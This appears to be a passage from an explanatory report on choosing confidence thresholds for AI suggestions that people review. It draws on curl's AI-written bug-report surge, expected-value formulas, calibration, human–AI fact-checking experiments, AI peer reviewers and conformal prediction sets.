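Acceptance also depended on what people expected. Some participants first saw a short introduction, which they looked at for 15 seconds on average. It stated the program's accuracy, gave examples of its decisions or let them adjust its sensitivity. People who saw an introduction gave the cautious version an acceptance score of 5.23, compared with 4.56 from those who didn't. The introductions did not significantly change acceptance of the over-detecting version, which had already come close to people's expectations.

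#### Why programmers may want the opposite

The time it takes to recover from a false alarm can explain why a conservative policy suits code review better. A programmer may have to trace a warning through several files to find that it is wrong, while someone who reads an email anyway needs only a moment to see that a highlight is wrong.

Which errors users notice also depends on the task. Someone reading an email can see that the program missed a meeting request in it, but a programmer usually can't see that the AI missed a bug, which may surface months later or never. Kocielnik and colleagues make a similar point about film recommendations, where viewers notice a bad suggestion but not a good film that the system left out.

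User satisfaction is a poor guide to the right threshold when misses are hard to see. If the tool's developers raise the threshold to keep people from switching it off, they need another way to measure missed bugs, such as planting known bugs or tracing later failures back to the original review.

### Bug reports from strangers

In open-source software, the people who check the suggestions often don't control the threshold. Anyone can run an AI over public code and send the results to the project's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers have to investigate, because ignoring a real security flaw could harm their users. The sender does none of that work, so if the project offers a reward, sending a report can be worthwhile even when it is very unlikely to be right.

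Daniel Stenberg's project, curl, transfers data over the internet and runs on phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. In 2025 and early 2026, it received many worthless AI-written vulnerability reports. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the evidence of a crash was made up. The project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

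After that, the reports improved but the workload increased. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that worthless reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports identified a real vulnerability, a share at least as high as in 2024. A growing share of the rest described ordinary bugs. *The pressure* (2026) reports that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

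At that precision, maintainers investigate six or seven reports for each vulnerability. By the rule that a list saves effort if its precision exceeds 1/α, these reports probably save effort, because experts have examined curl's code for decades and finding another vulnerability by hand would surely take longer than checking seven reports. But the rule only compares two ways of finding the same flaws, and maintainers may not have time for either. Assessing one report takes hours to days, and the better reports take longer because they are more detailed. Stenberg was spending nearly every working day on reports and worried about the health of the team.

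#### A month without reports

The maintainers then accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, as they had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), they felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving documentation. Stenberg could not yet tell whether the pause had helped attackers, but thought it unlikely.

No backlog of reports arrived after the pause. Stenberg's newsletter, *Daniel's week* of August 8, 2026, counts seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability.

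The pause still risked delaying the response to a serious flaw. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced that the October 14 release would fix 22 security flaws, including curl's first high-severity one since 2023. The team had brought the release forward because of a report about that flaw. If the report had come in July, it would have had to wait until August.

#### Making the sender do the checking

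Better AI has not solved the problem of invalid reports everywhere. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes this to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed the reviewers. TechSpot describes the measure as temporary in *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026).

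Google's reviewers were still getting mostly invalid reports months after curl's had improved. Rewards may be part of the reason, since Google still offered them and curl had stopped. But they can't be the whole reason, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend as curl. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey in which the burden was heaviest on large projects, whose maintainers named burnout as their top concern.

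*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft checked AI findings before sending them to maintainers. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects, an average of about 16 per project. GitHub and Microsoft, rather than the maintainers, did the work of sorting through the raw findings.

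## Choosing how many suggestions to show

GitHub and Microsoft had to decide which of their thousands of findings maintainers should spend time on. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold is likewise deciding whether a reviewer should spend time on each candidate the AI produces.

### The rule for a single suggestion

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for what OpenAI's code reviewer should weigh before it posts a finding. In shorter notation, it is

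Expected value = pS − V − (1 − p)F

Here p is the chance that the suggestion is correct, S is what the reviewer saves if it is, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the further harm of a false alarm, such as a needless change to working code. The reviewer pays V either way. The suggestion is worth showing if the expected value is positive, which is the case when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose V and F are both 5 minutes. If the AI suspects a bug that would otherwise take up an hour of someone's time, S is 60, and the suggestion is worth showing when p is above 10/65, or about 15%. If it suspects a small inconsistency that would take up 10 minutes, p has to be above 10/15, or about 67%.

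If a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to check, F is zero and the condition becomes p > V/S. When S is the time needed to find the item by hand, this is the earlier rule that a list saves effort if its precision exceeds 1/α. If S is no larger than V, the suggestion isn't worth showing even if it is certain to be correct.

S should include only what the suggestion changes. A reviewer who would have found the item anyway saves the search time, and one who would have missed it avoids the harm of the miss. Suppose the legal reviewer finds half of the unsuggested documents, each search takes three minutes, and a missed document loses the team two hours. S is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 120, or 61.5 minutes. With V and F at 20 seconds each, a suggestion is worth showing if it has at least about a 1% chance of being correct. If the team counted only the three minutes of searching, the threshold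 would be 20%. The threshold therefore depends heavily on S, which is often the least certain input.

The rule applies to the suggestions that a lower threshold would add, which are usually less accurate than the list as a whole. In the running example, half of the suggestions on the over-inclusive list are relevant, but only 24 (21%) of the 112 it adds to the conservative list are. If S is three minutes and V is 20 seconds, adding them is worthwhile only if F is below about 24 seconds.

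### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the suggestions with a p of 0.3 are correct. Many AI systems produce uncalibrated scores. In the software requirements study by Huang and colleagues, only 34% of the links with a confidence of 1.00 were correct. The other links, nearly all with a confidence of 0.90 or 0.95, were correct only 8% of the time.

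An engineer who believed those scores would show every link, whether the required p was 15% or 67%. An engineer who used the actual rates would show only the links with a confidence of 1.00 if the required p was 15%, and no links if it was 67%.

To calibrate scores, a team needs suggestions that someone has already judged. It can group them by score and replace each score with the share of suggestions in that group that were correct. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) use a smoother version in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*. They put the scores from different searches on a common scale, then fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. The curve leaves the order of the suggestions essentially unchanged, so calibration helps a team decide where to cut the list but not which suggestions to put at the top.

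Calibration can also go out of date. If relevant documents become rarer, precision falls, and a suggestion with the same score is less likely to be correct.

### Suggestions that compete for attention

The formula treats each suggestion as if it were the only one. If a longer list makes the reviewer less careful, an extra suggestion also lowers the value of those already on the list.

Suppose a code review contains ten correct comments, each worth 60 minutes to the programmer, and each further comment makes the programmer one percentage point less likely to act on each of them. An extra comment then loses the programmer an average of 6 minutes (10 × 0.01 × 60), on top of V and F. For a suspected bug with an S of 60, the required p rises from 15% to 16/65, or about 25%.

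That calculation assumes that every extra comment is equally harmful. But a programmer might read 15 comments carefully and give up altogether when there are 30. A threshold applied to each suggestion separately can't account for this, so the team has to compare the results of whole lists. In the earlier overload example, many of the extra suggestions might have passed the rule individually, but the longer list still lowered team recall.

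### A fixed amount of reviewing time

Berry's formula starts from the largest share of a collection that people are willing to check. A team with a fixed number of hours can instead rank suggestions by expected value per minute of checking and stop when the time runs out. The table applies this method to four made-up findings, with F set to 5 minutes for each.

| Suspected problem | p | S (minutes) | V (minutes) | Expected value (minutes) | Expected value per minute of checking |
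|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 60% | 60 | 10 | 24.0 | 2.4 |
| Wrong calculation | 50% | 30 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Security flaw | 30% | 120 | 15 | 17.5 | 1.2 |
| Misspelt label | 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All four pass the rule for a single suggestion. A programmer with 15 minutes should check the crash and the calculation, which would save an expected 31.5 minutes. A programmer who ranked the suggestions by confidence would check the misspelt label first, then the crash, and have too little time left for the calculation, so the expected saving would be only about 25 minutes. With half an hour, the programmer could also check the security flaw. Ranking by confidence is good enough when all the suggestions take equally long to check and matter equally, as in the legal example.

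#### When one find is enough

The value of a suggestion can also depend on what the reviewer has already found. A patent examiner needs only one earlier document that describes the invention to reject an application, and further ones add nothing. Fletcher and Stevenson therefore recommend reading the next document only if

chance that it settles the question × value of knowing the answer > cost of reading it

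Knowing the answer becomes less valuable as the examiner becomes surer of it, either by finding such a document or by reading the most likely ones and finding nothing.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested this on 1,000 patents, half of which had an earlier document that invalidated them. When both kinds of wrong decision were treated as equally bad, their simplest rule required reading 5.9 documents per patent and led to the right decision for 91.8% of patents. A method designed to reach a recall target required reading 2,148 documents per patent and always led to the right decision.

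Fletcher and Stevenson treat a wrong decision as equivalent to reading 500 documents. By that measure, the extra 8.2 percentage points of accuracy justify reading about 41 more documents, so a method that requires reading over 2,000 more is not worthwhile. If a wrong decision were equivalent to reading 100,000 documents, the extra reading would be worthwhile, although the stopping rule would then also require more reading.

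*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) traces recall targets to legal work, where a team has to hand over every relevant document, and argues that these targets fit medical reviews poorly. Recall counts every study equally, but one large trial may settle a question while several small ones add almost nothing to the answer.

### Letting the system decide the clear cases

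With two thresholds, the system accepts candidates that score above the upper one and rejects those that score below the lower one, so people only have to decide about the rest.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) describes how to get the most from a given number of reviews. If false positives and false negatives count equally and the reviewer is always right, reviewing a suggestion that has probability p of being correct prevents an error with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Reviews are therefore most useful when p is near 0.5, while at 0.98 only one in 50 changes the outcome. If the aim is a high F1, the best single cut-off is half the highest F1 the system can reach, so reviews may be most useful at a score below 0.5.

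Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 candidates at a time. In the main simulation, half the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1. That distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 without review. Reviewing 20% of the candidates raised F1 to about 0.93 at most. Further reviews added less and less because they covered increasingly clear cases. Precision rose quickly with the first reviews and then levelled off, while recall rose more gradually.

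People had to do more reviews to reach the same F1 when most scores were near 0 than when most were near 1. The two sets of scores are roughly mirror images, so Muric and Minton's explanation that the first set of predictions is less confident seems unlikely. A more likely explanation is that true items were rarer in the first set and F1 gives no credit for correct rejections. Reviewers looking for rare items will therefore probably need more reviews than in the main simulation.

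Muric and Minton also applied the method to their own system for matching records that may describe the same person or thing. It reached an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of the pairs reviewed. However, they had no correct answers to compare with and calculated F1 from the system's own probabilities, so an overconfident system would score just as well.

#### If the reviewers make mistakes

Real reviewers make mistakes, so a narrower range of suggestions is worth sending to them. In the legal case described by Keeling and colleagues, reviewers rejected 4.6% of the relevant documents and accepted 55% of the irrelevant ones. If those error rates held at every score, reviewers would improve on the software's decisions only where p was between about 0.37 and 0.91. Above 0.91, they would reject more relevant documents than irrelevant ones.

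The lower limit is less believable than the upper one, because reviewers would probably be more sceptical of documents with low scores. It also gives a missed document no more weight than a wrong one, which few legal teams would accept.

### A test with real people

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured where people improve an AI's decisions and where they worsen them. The August 2026 version describes two online fact-checking experiments. In the first, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false. For each statement, they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o that it was true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20.

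People were right 73.5% of the time, while always following the AI would have given 73.3%. But they did much better than the AI on statements where it put the probability at 50%, getting 62% of them right. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

People therefore gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing people's undue distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. But an earlier study they cite found that radiologists distrusted the AI and were not overconfident.

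People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. This seems to have harmed their judgement only modestly.

#### What policy follows

These results suggest letting the AI decide when its probability is below 33% or above 69%, and leaving the statements in between to people. In the second experiment, a different 2,000 people tried this policy and four others. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to judge.

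| Who decides | Correct | Seconds of human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% | 0 |
| People, without the AI's prediction | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| People, with one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 |
| AI for clear cases, people with its probability for the rest | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI for clear cases, people without its prediction for the rest | 74.7% | 16 |

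Dividing the work between people and the AI was only a few points more accurate than leaving all of it to either one, but it took less than half as much human time as having people decide everything. Showing people the AI's probabilities for the middle cases made no significant difference, since those probabilities were not very informative.

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to it as they had to GPT-4o. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best division of work would give people 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy to 86.7%. Letting people decide everything would lower it to 83.0%. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous entries in the answer key, so people may have even less to add than estimated.

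A list of suggestions for rare items would need different cut-offs from those in the experiment, where about two-thirds of the statements were true and both kinds of error counted equally. If missing an item does serious harm, discarding everything below 33% would lose too much. By the rule for a single suggestion, the suspected bug with an S of 60 is worth checking at anything above 15%. With automatic acceptance, there is also nobody reviewing the AI's most confident mistakes.

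### Different thresholds for different findings

An AI can be reliable about one kind of problem and unreliable about another. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues tested twelve AI systems that review scientific papers, using 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. They planted errors in some copies to count how many each system found, and used untouched copies to count false flags.

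Of the flags that leading systems raised about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. For general problems, such as a contradiction between two parts of a paper, 3% of flags were false. Mathematics accounted for half of all false flags in both fields.

With V and F at 5 minutes and S at 60, all these flags would be worth showing, even the machine-learning flags about mathematics, of which at most a third were correct. With S at 10, the general flags would easily pass the 67% threshold, the astrophysics flags about mathematics would barely pass, and the machine-learning ones would fail. But checking a derivation may take longer than five minutes. If V is 20 minutes, a mathematics flag with S at 60 needs a p of at least 38%, and the machine-learning ones fail again. A team should therefore calibrate p and estimate S and V separately for each type of finding.

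The gap between 3% and 67% may be partly due to how the researchers judged the flags. They checked mathematics flags with computer algebra and general ones with a panel of three AI models, which often disagreed. No person checked the verdicts on false flags. The researchers also put ambiguous flags in a separate category, so a flag they did not count as false was not necessarily correct.

The instructions given to the AI can shift the balance between precision and recall more for one type of error than for another. With short instructions that listed what to look for, GPT-5.5 found 90.5% of the planted mathematics errors in astrophysics, and 17.1% of all its flags on untouched papers were false. With much longer instructions, it found 75.6% of those errors and slightly more of the general errors, and 3.4% of its flags were false. Someone who cares most about the mathematics might use the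 short instructions to check it and the long ones for everything else.

The right threshold for a type of finding can also depend on where the finding appears. OpenAI's code reviewer accepts separate instructions for each repository or part of one, so a company could ask to see more of the doubtful findings in its payment system than in a prototype.

### Measuring what the rule needs

The review software can record how long people take to accept, correct or reject each suggestion, which gives V. Time per addition should include the searching beforehand, which is often most of the work. F is harder to observe. One way to measure the loss of attention is to randomly assign reviewers the long or the short list and compare how often each group accepts the correct suggestions that appear on both.

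A team can plant items to find out what people and the AI miss. If it hides 50 known relevant documents among the unmarked ones and the reviewer finds 25, the addition rate is about 50%, give or take 14 percentage points. The team can also plant wrong suggestions to measure how many the reviewer accepts.

The planted items have to be about as hard to find as the real ones, and people can misjudge this. Zubeldia and colleagues graded the errors they planted as subtle, clear or blatant. In the machine-learning papers, the AI systems found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of the clear ones. Many of the subtle ones were typos, which were easier to spot than results that contradicted the methods.

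#### Sampling what the AI left out

Planted items can't show how many real items the AI left unmarked, but a random sample of the unmarked documents can. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the calculation, which is simpler if reviewers have already checked every suggestion:

Missed items = unmarked documents × share of the sample that is relevant

The team then uses this estimate in the usual formula for recall.

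Suppose the legal team's collection has 100,000 documents instead of 1,000, with everything else in proportion. The team reads 400 randomly chosen unmarked documents and finds about as many relevant ones as expected. The ranges below use Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion.

| | Over-inclusive policy | Conservative policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions | 9,600 | 7,200 |
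| Unmarked documents | 80,800 | 92,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample of 400 | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated missed items | 404 | 2,760 |
| Estimated recall of the AI | 96% | 72% |
| 95% range for recall | 87% to 99% | 60% to 82% |

For the conservative policy, 12 of the 400 sampled documents, or 3%, were relevant, with a range of 1.7% to 5.2%, so the AI could have missed about 1,600 to 4,800 relevant documents. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising a "margin of error of ±5%" when they mean only a random sample of 385 documents. The sample of 400 is slightly larger, but the range for recall is still 22 percentage points wide.

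Small samples can also make an AI look perfect. Under the over-inclusive policy, about one in seven samples of 400 documents would contain no relevant documents, which would give an estimated recall of 100%. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own system a reason to take small samples. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 documents sampled from each side of the cut-off, the true recall was 25% but the estimates averaged 31%.

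Mistakes by the people reading the sample can distort the estimate in the other direction. If they wrongly mark 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, they will report about six relevant documents instead of two under the over-inclusive policy. Estimated recall then drops from 96% to 89%.

To estimate its own recall instead of the AI's, a team has to sample from everything outside the final set, including rejected suggestions. It should also avoid using the same sample to decide when to stop and to report the result. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that this biases the reported range, because the team is more likely to stop when the sample happens to look good.

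An estimate based on the AI's own probabilities takes less work. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes adding them up over all the unread documents to get the expected number of relevant ones. The result depends heavily on how well calibrated the lowest probabilities are. If the 80,800 unmarked documents have an average probability of 0.2% but 0.5% of them are relevant, the estimate will be 162 missed documents instead of about 400.

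#### The same check in systematic reviews

Researchers who screen studies for a systematic review can also check a sample of the studies they exclude. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a deliberately over-inclusive screening rule that kept 1,870 records and excluded 840. An independent rater judged 120 records from each group, and the published figures imply that 75 of the kept records and 11 of the excluded ones were eligible.

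Dividing 75 by 86 gives a recall of 87%, but that is too low because the sample included one in seven of the excluded records and only about one in 16 of the kept ones. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that recall was 93.8% and that 77 eligible records were lost. The estimate of 77 is based on only 11 eligible records found among the excluded ones, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 45 to 130.

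Without such a sample, a review can only measure recall against what at least one of its methods found. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), all four original screening methods rejected 209 records, so nobody read their full texts. A later AI run kept 13 of the 209. A second look at the titles and abstracts of those 13 showed that 11 were clearly irrelevant but two should have gone on to a full reading. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 196 also needed one.

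## Ways of showing suggestions that ease the trade-off

The over-inclusive list in the running example contains the conservative list's 80 suggestions plus 112 weaker ones. A team can therefore show all 192 and label each as strong or weak, so that the reviewer need not treat them all alike.

### Strong and weak suggestions in separate tiers

With one long list, the ideal reviewer from the signal detection example knows only that half the suggestions are relevant. If the list is split into strong and weak tiers, the reviewer knows that 90% of the strong suggestions are relevant but only 21% of the weak ones, and can require more evidence before accepting a weak one.

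| | One long list | One short list | Long list in two tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents missed | 19 | 23 | 14 |
| Wrong documents kept | 15 | 7 | 9 |
| Total errors | 34 | 30 | 23 |

The reviewer now accepts 98% of the correct strong suggestions and 64% of the correct weak ones, instead of 84% of each. This results in fewer total errors than either single list, although neither the AI nor the reviewer has improved.

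Real reviewers may gain less. They still have 192 suggestions to check, and those who never open the weak tier are in effect following the conservative policy. The labels also have to be accurate. A tier labelled "certain" would have misled the engineers in the study by Huang and colleagues, because most links with the maximum confidence score were wrong.

There is some evidence that graded labels help. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe found in 2017 that graded marks on images can be more effective than all-or-nothing ones, according to *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024). That paper's own experiments tested how the wording of a label affects people.

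### "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely"

The 152 participants were students at the University of Warwick. Each looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had edited in. A simulated AI showed a message beside the image instead of drawing a box on it. It flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, which gives a recall of 67% and a precision of 18%. Each student saw only one of four versions.

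| Message on flagged images | Message on all other images | Average share of students' cancer reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer Present | None | 67.6% |
| Cancer Likely | None | 61.0% |
| Cancer Present | Cancer Absent | 64.6% |
| Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely | 61.6% |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. False alarms hardly differed between the versions, but misses did. Students missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on flagged images and nothing appeared on the rest. Patterson and Kunar published the miss rates as a graph without numbers, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

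The message on the unflagged images seems to have mattered more than the choice between "present" and "likely". Students missed more cancers when every image had a message (p = 0.007), while the wording alone made no significant difference to misses (p = 0.19). An all-clear message also widened the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers. A legal team should therefore probably leave unmarked documents blank, because stamping them "not relevant" could lower the addition rate further.

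Tentative wording narrowed the gap between flagged and unflagged cancers, but partly because students who saw "Cancer Likely" on flagged images and nothing on the others missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this result, and it did not recur when the other images were labelled "Cancer Not Likely". If tentative wording does make people dismiss correct suggestions, it lowers the acceptance rate without helping them find anything else.

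These experiments are only indirect evidence about tiers. No student saw both wordings, and "Cancer Likely" was correct exactly as often as "Cancer Present". In a tiered list, the two labels would mark suggestions that differ in reliability, so a reviewer would have good reason to treat them differently.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

A team could instead tell reviewers the AI's accuracy once, before they start. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) tested this online with 645 people. Each looked at 200 mammograms, 12 of them with cancer. A control group of 44 saw no suggestions. The others saw red boxes from one of three simulated AIs, and half of them first read how often the AI would highlight the cancer.

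| Recall in the statement | Boxes on a cancer | Boxes elsewhere | Precision | Effect of the statement on misses | Effect of the statement on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | 51 | 7% | None found | More |
| 67% | 8 | 49 | 14% | None found | More |
| 83% | 10 | 48 | 17% | None found | None found |

People missed fewer cancers with a better AI, whether or not they knew its accuracy. Across the three AIs, people who had read a statement of the AI's accuracy raised more false alarms and were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, and the statement had no other clear effects.

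Kunar and colleagues suggest that knowing the accuracy may lead people to trust the system too much, but they also mention that people who learned of a low accuracy may have stopped using the AI. The control group's results support the second explanation. At 33% and 67%, people who had read the statement raised about as many false alarms as people without any boxes, while those who had not read it tended to raise fewer. The statement seems to have cancelled a benefit of the boxes rather than made people worse than they would have been without them. The first explanation doesn't fit the pattern very well, because a figure of 83% should inspire the most trust, yet the statement made no difference at that level.

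The statement also covered only recall. Someone who read it learned that the AI would highlight the cancer 67% of the time, but not that only 14% of the boxes in that condition were on a cancer. Telling reviewers both the precision and the recall would make sense, but Kunar and colleagues did not test this.

### A filter between the AI and the reader

Labels leave every suggestion on the list. A second AI can shorten the list by discarding weak suggestions before people review it.

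*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured what such a filter removes. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. We call a criticism useful if the scientists considered it correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and each could make at most five criticisms per paper.

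The researchers then calculated what authors would have received from different panels of three reviewers, using the 53 papers with complete data. The filter was GPT-5.4, which discarded every criticism it did not classify as useful. A criticism counted as unique if no other reviewer on the panel made a similar one. All figures are averages per paper.

| Panel | Filter | Criticisms | Not useful | Useful and unique | Not useful for each useful and unique one |
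|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | No | 25.8 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 3.74 |
| 3 humans | Yes | 11.8 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 2.79 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | No | 21.4 | 11.5 | 3.9 | 2.95 |
| 2 humans, 1 AI | Yes | 11.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 2.14 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | No | 17.1 | 8.4 | 3.5 | 2.40 |
| 1 human, 2 AIs | Yes | 10.2 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 1.95 |
| 3 AIs | No | 12.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 2.89 |
| 3 AIs | Yes | 9.4 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 2.92 |

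The panel of one human and two AIs with a filter had the least noise. For each useful and unique criticism, it produced 1.95 that were not useful, while three humans without a filter produced 3.74. But the filtered panel gave authors only 2.1 useful and unique criticisms per paper, compared with 3.9 from the three humans.

Most of the reduction in noise came from changing the panel. For one human and two AIs, the filter lowered the ratio only from 2.40 to 1.95. It removed about seven criticisms per paper, including 1.4 useful and unique ones, which reduced the number of those from 3.5 to 2.1. Without the filter, a reader would have to read about five more criticisms to find each additional useful and unique one, so the filter is worthwhile only if that criticism is worth less to the reader than the time spent. An editor with hundreds of submissions might accept the loss, but an author who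 wants to improve a paper probably would not.

With three AIs, the filter did not improve the ratio of useful and unique criticisms to useless ones, because it discarded about a third of each. Replacing one human with an AI and leaving out the filter looks better. Authors would still get 3.9 useful and unique criticisms, with 11.5 useless ones instead of 14.6. The limit of five criticisms per AI probably accounts for part of this reduction, since the human reviews contained nearly nine on average.

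#### Why the filter discards good criticisms

Filtering criticisms by significance is difficult because people often disagree about what is significant. When two scientists rated the same criticism on a three-level scale of significance, they agreed only 60% of the time.

A filter may also have the same blind spots as the AI it checks. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. A specialist called the comment irrelevant, because the physicists keep those details inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and nobody expects them to publish everything. Another model that lacks information about this custom could easily let the criticism through.

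AI judges can also be too lenient. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as useful, while an AI judge rated 88.9% as useful on a 78-paper benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the study.

This leniency makes another of their results harder to interpret. When they raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five criticisms per paper to 15, the average number it made rose from 3.6 to 7.4. Its recall of the useful points that human reviewers had made rose from 26.6% to 42.3%, and its precision rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. If the AI judge was right, the lower limit had been excluding good criticisms without improving precision. Checking for this makes sense before adding a filter.

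Authors can't recover a useful criticism if the filter deletes it. The software could instead move rejected criticisms to a separate tier for weaker ones, where authors who have time could still read them.

### Prediction sets

When a question has exactly one right answer, such as which issue in a lawsuit a document mainly concerns, the AI can offer a set of possible answers, with more of them when it is less certain. Conformal prediction is a method for building these sets so that a chosen share of them, called the coverage, contain the right answer.

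The method needs a calibration step. Suppose lawyers have already sorted nine documents by issue, and the AI gave the correct issues these probabilities:

0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

For 80% coverage, the team adds one to the number of documents, multiplies by 0.8 and rounds up any fraction, which gives 8. The eighth-highest probability is 0.30, so each new set includes every issue with a probability of at least 0.30. For 90% coverage, the team uses the ninth-highest probability, 0.10.

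If a tenth document comes from the same source as the other nine, the probability of its correct issue is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It will therefore be in the top eight 80% of the time, and in those cases the set will contain the correct issue.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "contract" | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability of "patent" | 0.06 | 0.35 |
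| Probability of "employment" | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Set at 80% coverage | Contract | Contract, patent |
| Set at 90% coverage | Contract | Contract, patent, employment |

This works even if the AI's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor ones lead to longer sets. But the coverage is an average, so it may be much lower for a rare issue, and the guarantee no longer holds if new documents differ from those used for calibration. Nine documents are far too few in practice, because the threshold would depend heavily on which nine the team chose.

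#### Set size and human accuracy

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two extreme users. One always recognises the right answer if it is in the set, so only coverage matters. The other picks an answer from the set at random, so a long set greatly lowers their accuracy. With five answers and 95% coverage, the first user is right 95% of the time and the second 19%. With one answer and 80% coverage, both are right 80% of the time.

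*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested real people, randomly assigning each of 450 participants one of three tasks. Some had no help, some saw the AI's top three answers, and some saw a prediction set. Those with help knew how often their list would contain the right answer, but not which answer the AI ranked highest.

| | Object in a photograph | Emotion in an online comment | Type of name in a sentence |
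|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| AI's first choice is right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Top three contain the answer | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Prediction set contains the answer | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the prediction set | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |

In all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with prediction sets than with the top three answers. In the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with the top three. The sets did not contain the right answer more often, so people must have benefited from the shorter lists or from judging the AI's certainty by their length. However, people were significantly faster with the sets than with the top three answers only in the task about names.

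Cresswell and colleagues also repeated the emotion task with sets that averaged 2.77 answers instead of 2.49. Accuracy was 56.9%, down from 59.1%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a plausible reason for it is that fewer of the larger sets contained just one answer, and people did best with single-answer sets.

In the emotion and name tasks, people would have done better by always accepting the AI's first choice. They did better than that first choice only on the photographs, which they saw for less than a quarter of a second. The experiment therefore supports using prediction sets over a fixed list of three, but not over letting the AI decide.

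#### Having to choose from the set

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested whether people should be free to choose an answer outside the set the AI suggests. The study collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the AI's first choice was right 84.8%.

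At every coverage level worth using, people did better when they had to choose from the set than when they could also select "Other" and name a different category. Overconfidence may be the reason, as in the fact-checking experiments by Agarwal and colleagues.

People restricted to the set cannot answer correctly if the right answer is missing from it. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) studied cases where a person fails with the system but would have succeeded alone. They developed a way to keep such cases below a chosen frequency, and found that a designer has to trade these failures off against average accuracy.

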